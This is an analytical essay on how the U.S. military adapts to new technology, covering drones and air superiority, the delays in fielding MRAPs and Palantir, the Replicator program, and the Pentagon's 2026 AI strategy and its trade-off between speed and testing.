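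Barno and Bensahel say the F-35A remains important for high-intensity war, but they object to buying 1,763 of them. The calculation would be more useful if it included how many fighters the Air Force should give up and which missions it would then be unable to fly.

### Lucas's reply

Lucas (2024), an Air Force officer, answered them two months later in the same magazine. *The Drone Dilemma and the U.S. Air Force* argued that a one-way attack drone is more like a surface-to-surface missile than an aircraft, because it is launched from the ground at a target and never returns. If such weapons count, the record was already broken on February 25, 1991, when an Iraqi Scud missile killed 27 American service members in Saudi Arabia.

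This is a good answer on the record. Barno and Bensahel could restrict the claim to attacks by aircraft, but then Tower 22 may not count either. Either way, one successful attack on a base can't show that air superiority has ended, because air superiority has never meant that nobody gets hurt.

Lucas also pointed out that the Army and the Air Force share responsibility for air defense. A 1956 memorandum by Defense Secretary Charles Wilson made the Army mainly responsible for point defense, which protects a particular place, and the Air Force for area defense. The services have quarreled about this division ever since. Under it, a poorly defended base in Jordan is at least as much the Army's failure as the Air Force's. Barno credits the Army, his old service, with reacting to the problem and puts most of the blame on the Air Force.

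The missile comparison works less well for the small drones that dominate in Ukraine. A quadcopter that hovers over a trench, drops a grenade and flies home for another does the job of an attack aircraft. Lucas accepts that swarms may have made the old division of responsibilities obsolete, so he mainly disputes the claim of irrelevance. Barno and Bensahel do not seem to have replied to him in print.

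General James Slife, then the Air Force's second-ranking officer, conceded in *Airpower at Any Scale* that Tower 22 had ended the service's 70-year claim, and asked whether this was its "battleship moment". But he thought small drones would complement traditional aircraft rather than replace them.

### Does winning high up still help?

Slife was introducing a fall 2024 issue of an Air University journal devoted to the air littoral. The issue contains the best argument for Barno and Bensahel's position, from Grieco and Bremer, who say that control of the high sky no longer brings control of the low sky. In Mosul in 2016 and 2017, the United States had complete command of the air at altitude, yet the Islamic State's quadcopters killed or wounded dozens of Iraqi soldiers and nearly halted the ground advance. The low sky was already dangerous in the 1991 Gulf War, when guns and short-range missiles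 caused 71 percent of coalition aircraft losses. But those weapons could only threaten aircraft that came low, whereas drones let a side without an air force attack from the air. Drones are also cheap enough to send in constant rotation, so they can stay over a battlefield as crewed aircraft never could.

Mosul is better evidence than Tower 22, since the fighting there went on for months and nobody could blame it on one careless base.

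Grieco and Bremer also see an advantage for the United States that Barno and Bensahel miss. The United States mostly wants to stop others from seizing territory, and an invader needs control of the air more than a defender does. They cite a study finding that modern amphibious landings without air superiority succeeded only 14 percent of the time. If drones make air superiority nearly impossible, that would hurt a Chinese fleet heading for Taiwan more than it would hurt the U.S. Air Force. Kreuzer, in *Beyond Air Superiority*, another paper in the issue, likewise thinks that denying the air to both sides may sometimes be enough to deter an attack, though he accepts that conventional offensives probably still need air superiority.

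David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign, rejects nearly all of this. In *The Enduring Primacy of Air Superiority in Modern Warfare*, Deptula (2026) calls "air littoral" a needless name for low-altitude airspace and says the weapons at Tower 22 were cruise missiles, fired at an outpost with no air defenses assigned to it. More seriously, he argues that Ukraine relies on drones because it lacks artillery and modern aircraft, and it has lobbied persistently for F-16s. Drones crowd the sky only near the front line, and in his view the front line is static only because neither side won air superiority. By contrast, Israel won air superiority over Iran in June 2025 and quickly achieved its aims.

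The larger war with Iran in 2026 was a harder test, and its outcome counted against Deptula's side of the argument. In Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026), Bremer and Grieco write that American forces won air superiority over large parts of Iran above 20,000 feet. Iran still kept the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed with cheap, low-flying drones and missiles. Trench warfare could not explain the drones' role there. Bremer and Grieco have a stake in the concept they named, and Iran's missiles and America's limited patience also mattered. But the case shows that an air force can control the air at high altitude and still fail to protect what is on the surface.

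It does not show that the Air Force is irrelevant. Over six weeks the United States carried out its most intensive air campaign since 2003, which a fleet of quadcopters could not have done. Bremer and Grieco want aircraft that can loiter low for hours, mobile air defenses and cheap interceptors in large numbers, all of which an air force could buy.

### Defending against drones

Barno and Bensahel's least disputed claim in 2024 was that American troops lacked protection against drones, and two years later this was still true in at least one important place. On March 1, 2026, an Iranian drone killed six Army reservists at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and injured dozens more, according to a letter from Senator Tammy Baldwin (2026) to US Central Command. The Pentagon said the site was well prepared, but a soldier injured there said of its fortification, "I would put it in the none category", according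 to the Washington Examiner's *US troops detail chaos of deadliest strike on American forces* (2026).

In *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, Fried (2025) thinks aerial drones may not stay dominant because countermeasures are developing rapidly. This is a reasonable caution about any weapon four years into a war, but Ukraine's casualty figures show little sign of such a decline so far. They were near their peak for the year in September 2026.

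### Who is flying them?

Barno and Bensahel wrote in 2024 that uncrewed technology was making pilots "increasingly superfluous", but in Ukraine it has mostly moved them to the ground. The pilot of a first-person-view drone watches its camera feed through goggles and steers it into the target, so every such attack has a human in the loop. These pilots are also valuable targets. Slife notes that Ukrainian forces went after Russian drone pilots and destroyed Russian jammers before crossing the Dnipro River.

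Shahed-type long-range drones usually navigate without a pilot, but they generally fly to coordinates that a person entered before launch, so they don't choose what to hit. Neither kind of drone is an autonomous weapon system, so the casualty figures above provide very little evidence about machines deciding to kill.

Jamming is narrowing the difference. Both armies have responded to it with drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which the enemy can't jam, and with software that stays locked on a target the pilot has picked and finishes the attack alone. The next step is to let the software look for its own target. In Modern War Institute's *Autonomy Papers 2* (2026), Samuel Bendett and David Kirichenko already write of an accelerating autonomous arms race in Ukraine. According to Grieco and Bremer, China tested a swarm in 2023 that recovered from jamming and then found and destroyed a target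 without an operator's help.

Barno and Bensahel's 2024 column does not mention AI, and their 2022 column discusses it only as a way to find targets. Neither column covers the two main pressures toward autonomy, jamming and labor. A million piloted drones require many pilots, and an army short of people will want one operator to control dozens. But small drones in Ukraine often attack individual soldiers, the kind of target that Horowitz thinks machines are worst at judging, and a pilot watching through the camera can at least see whether a soldier is raising his hands to surrender.

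## Why do they think the Pentagon is slow to adopt new technology?

Barno and Bensahel's two main examples come from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In both cases, people at the front asked for something that already existed, and officials at home resisted for years.

### Mine-resistant vehicles

A Humvee has a flat bottom and sits low, so a bomb buried in the road sends much of its blast into the cabin. A mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle (MRAP) rides higher and has a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast outward. In February 2005, Marine commanders in western Iraq sent an urgent request for 1,169 MRAPs. The Marine Corps bought better-armored Humvees instead, and the Pentagon's inspector general later found that the officials handling the request had never sought money for it.

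Barno and Bensahel blame both the Army and the Marine Corps for the delay in buying mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs), and say it ended only when Robert Gates intervened directly. Gates became defense secretary in December 2006. The following spring he read in a newspaper that marines in MRAPs had come through about 300 attacks without a death, and in May 2007 he made the vehicles the Pentagon's top acquisition priority. The Pentagon eventually bought more than 20,000 of them for over $40 billion.

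The services had reasons to hesitate over MRAPs, which weighed at least twice as much as an armored Humvee, rolled over easily and were too heavy for many roads and bridges. The Pentagon had to order a lighter version for Afghanistan. Gates says in his memoir that the vehicles also competed for money with a new truck that the Army and Marines wanted for later wars.

It is harder to say how many troops died because of the delay. Steckler (2026) puts the number in the hundreds in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. But in 2012 the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared casualties in Army units with different vehicles and concluded that MRAPs saved no more lives than medium-armored vehicles costing about a third as much. The comparison is difficult because commanders would naturally send their best-protected vehicles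 down the most dangerous roads. If the economists are right, though, the services failed more by leaving troops in lightly armored vehicles than by refusing MRAPs in particular.

### Palantir

Palantir's software helps analysts search scattered intelligence reports for links between people, places and attacks. The Army already had a program of record for this work, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A). A program of record is an acquisition program with its own approved line in the defense budget.

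In July 2010 Major General Michael Flynn, the top military intelligence officer in Afghanistan, sent an urgent request for a better analytical tool. Some Army units asked for Palantir by name, but headquarters often steered them back to the Army's own system, DCGS-A. Barno and Bensahel write that Marine and special operations units had already used Palantir to prevent deadly attacks, and that the Army refused it because it threatened the Army's far less effective program.

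The Army responded that DCGS-A was supposed to draw on hundreds of intelligence sources and share the results with other services and agencies, while Palantir did only part of this and would tie the Army to one company's proprietary software. Some Army units did get Palantir. But in 2012 the Pentagon's own testing office judged DCGS-A not operationally effective, which badly weakened the Army's case.

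Palantir sued in 2016 over the Army's plan to develop the next version of DCGS-A. A federal judge ruled that the Army had broken the law by not properly considering whether a commercial product would meet its needs, and an appeals court agreed in 2018. The rulings ended the deadlock, and the Army picked Palantir in 2019, nearly nine years after Flynn's request. By then, most American troops had left Afghanistan.

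Palantir is now an incumbent itself, and its Maven system helps run American targeting. Steckler cites an official who said that computer vision raised the number of targets processed per day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. The Army's old worry about depending on one supplier looks more reasonable than it did in 2010.

### Who pays, and for which war?

Huminski, in Diplomatic Courier, quotes a line from the book that applies to both cases: "the commanders were at war, but the acquisition programs were not." Barno and Bensahel attribute this to a structural tension between the combatant commands, which worry about today's fight, and the services, which worry about tomorrow's and control most of the money for equipment. A commander in Baghdad who desperately needed a vehicle could depend on an office in Virginia that was saving for a different one.

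In their 2018 column, Barno and Bensahel also blamed spending on older systems, which leaves too little for new ones, and a "broken" acquisition system that takes decades to develop a weapon, by which time its technology is old.

Steckler's evidence supports the first of these, though it suggests that Congress deserves much of the blame. The Air Force has tried for over a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and buy something better able to survive jamming. The appropriations committees have repeatedly blocked the retirement because they didn't like the replacement plans. Huminski's complaint that the book doesn't criticize politicians enough also applies here.

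The other causes concern how officers learn and get promoted. In an exercise with a predictable script, nobody discovers that the equipment doesn't work. Schools that encourage officers to think alike produce fewer who would question the equipment. An officer who expects to be punished for failure has little reason to try an unfinished machine.

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes how the Army began pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones in 2014. The Shadows took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in weather that Apaches could handle, and some units left them behind when they deployed. The Army nevertheless kept the program until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its "dogged commitment" to the pairing. The Army did adopt a drone in this case, but it chose a poor one and took a decade to admit it. The causes Barno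 and Bensahel identify also explain this delay, so their diagnosis is about an institution that is slow to correct its mistakes.

The book ends with 20 recommendations to address these shortcomings, including unscripted exercises. Such exercises might have exposed the Shadow's problems quickly, but they would have helped less with MRAPs or Palantir, because the services already knew what the troops wanted and were arguing about whose program would lose money. To win that kind of argument, a wartime commander needs either his own budget or a fast way to appeal to the defense secretary.

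### Eight barriers

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as his case study. Barno and Bensahel's book summary and 2018 column cover about half of them.

| Barrier | An example from Steckler | Do Barno and Bensahel name it as a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models do about 30 percent worse on small onboard computers than in the lab | No |
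| Cultural inertia | The Army treated Shadows as helpers for helicopter pilots | Yes |
| Bureaucratic processes | One office managed the Switchblade drone's airframe and another its munition | Yes |
| Political obstacles | Congress kept the Global Hawk | Partly |
| Industrial challenges | Chinese drones make up 90 percent of the US commercial market | No |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew in 2013 but was not ready for operations until 2019 | No |
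| Integration | Units received new drones without guidance on how to use them | Partly |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | No, though they foresaw pressure to remove people from decisions |

Data may be their biggest omission. An MRAP works on the day it arrives, but an AI system has to learn from examples, and the US military has done a poor job of keeping them. The manager of an Army AI project said in 2024 that its data was unlabeled and "spread out all over the place." A Navy technology officer said the service captures only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produce.

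Barno and Bensahel also say little about trust. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a US warship captain put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. His caution was sensible, since nobody had given him the doctrine or training to judge the system, though Barno and Bensahel might see it as risk aversion.

Steckler's study also challenges Barno and Bensahel's larger argument that improving the ability to adapt is just as important as preparing. He expects a major war to quickly remove most political and bureaucratic resistance, but not the shortage of factories, batteries and rare earth minerals. He concludes that what the military built, tested and trained with beforehand will matter far more than what it can improvise during the fighting. For drones, adaptation and preparation are hard to separate, because an army can't adapt with equipment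 that nobody can make.

### What became of Replicator?

Barno and Bensahel recommended in 2018 that the Pentagon buy cheap autonomous systems in large numbers, and Replicator was its main attempt to do so. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the program in August 2023 and promised thousands of systems within two years. By the deadline the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds, according to a former official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). The program's former director said thousands more were on contract when he left in the summer of 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

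Most of the drones delivered were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each. The Pentagon sought $300 million for Replicator from its 2023 budget and received $200 million for 2024. Even if the Pentagon had spent all $500 million on Switchblades, it would have bought only 5,000. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, though most are far cheaper and simpler.

Barno and Bensahel's argument gets strong support from two officials who worked on Replicator, who told Steckler that bureaucracy was a large part of the trouble. Hicks had avoided creating a separate budget line to move faster, so the money came through the services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft.

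But haste also hurt Replicator. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Responsible Statecraft, some systems were unreliable and others were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when officials selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command many different drones at once, a problem that giving the program its own budget would not have solved.

Replicator then moved to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. In Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’*, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the group would work on larger one-way attack drones, while a separate program called Drone Dominance would buy small ones. Replicator's defenders told The Washington Times (2025) that it had succeeded in its broader aim of changing how the Pentagon buys things. The best evidence for them may be LUCAS, a cheap American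 copy of the Shahed. Its maker, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was in combat within a year. But LUCAS came from a different program, which began in 2022.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. His memorandum sets up seven projects (Department of War, 2026, as the administration now also calls the Defense Department). One tests new ways to fight with and against AI, including swarms. Another develops AI agents for planning and battle management, and a third gives commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff.

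Several of the orders address obstacles that Barno and Bensahel had complained about:

- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in law.
- Budget officials will review the funding of exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI.
- Each project has a single accountable leader, who must show progress every month.

Hegseth also addresses data, which they had overlooked. The services had 30 days to deliver catalogs of their data, and any office that refuses a data request from the Pentagon's AI office must justify the refusal within a week.

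The rule on exercises could easily backfire. Barno and Bensahel want units to be free to discover in exercises that something doesn't work. But a commander who might lose funding for leaving AI out has a reason to include it and report that it went well, much as Army aviation did with the Shadow.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. He said Ukraine's lesson was that a military needs a system built to adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). That is very close to Barno and Bensahel's view.

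The command is meant to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, responsible for both buying drones and fighting with them. This is meant to address the split between services and combatant commands. The command would have "service-like authorities", and spending decisions would move closer to frontline units. Special Operations Command is a precedent, since it has its own budget and can buy its own equipment. That probably helps explain why its units could use Palantir while Army brigades were still asking for it.

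The command does not exist yet. A team called Project Agincourt is working toward the command's October 2027 target and plans to send President Trump a nominee for commander by January 7. The command needs legislation for its full powers, but Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't act, according to a November memorandum obtained by Vincent. Funding is less certain. Hegseth wants $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems through budget reconciliation, which avoids a Senate filibuster, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. But Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reports that the bill's passage is in doubt.

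If the bill fails, the Pentagon will have to decide what to give up. In June it said it would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect drone spending (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). That decision would be a better test of whether anything has changed than the new headquarters. Huminski wrote in 2021 that the Pentagon tends to solve its own failures "by creating more of itself", and that its rapid-buying offices slow down as their early drive wears off. The new command would follow two earlier efforts, Replicator and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, in little more than three years.

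### Speed and testing

In his memorandum, Hegseth lists testing among the "blockers" to eliminate and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He also tells officials to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of public release, which leaves very little time to test how they behave in military work. The Pentagon had already ordered a staff cut of nearly 74 percent at its testing office in May 2025, according to Steckler.

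Barno and Bensahel do not discuss the trade-off between speed and testing in their summary of the book or in their columns on AI, helicopters and drones. They had little reason to in their main cases, because other armies had used mine-resistant vehicles for decades and marines had already tried Palantir in combat. An AI model released last month would have no comparable record of use in the field.

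Rushing new weapons into service has often gone badly. The Army hurried the M-16 rifle into Vietnam, where it jammed, and in the Second World War the United States lost more B-29 bombers to engine trouble than to the enemy. But Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from a year or two to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

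Steckler proposes testing systems in proportion to their cost and complexity, so that troops can try cheap drones in the field while advanced autonomous aircraft get years of evaluation. This is mostly right, but cost is a poor guide to how much testing software needs. A soldier can see that a drone has missed, but an analyst may never learn that a model put the wrong building on a target list, and that model could be cheap and already in use at every headquarters.

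Testing can also speed adoption. The captain who put off his AI update might have installed it if he had seen good results from realistic trials. In the Palantir dispute, the Pentagon's testers reported that the Army's own system didn't work.
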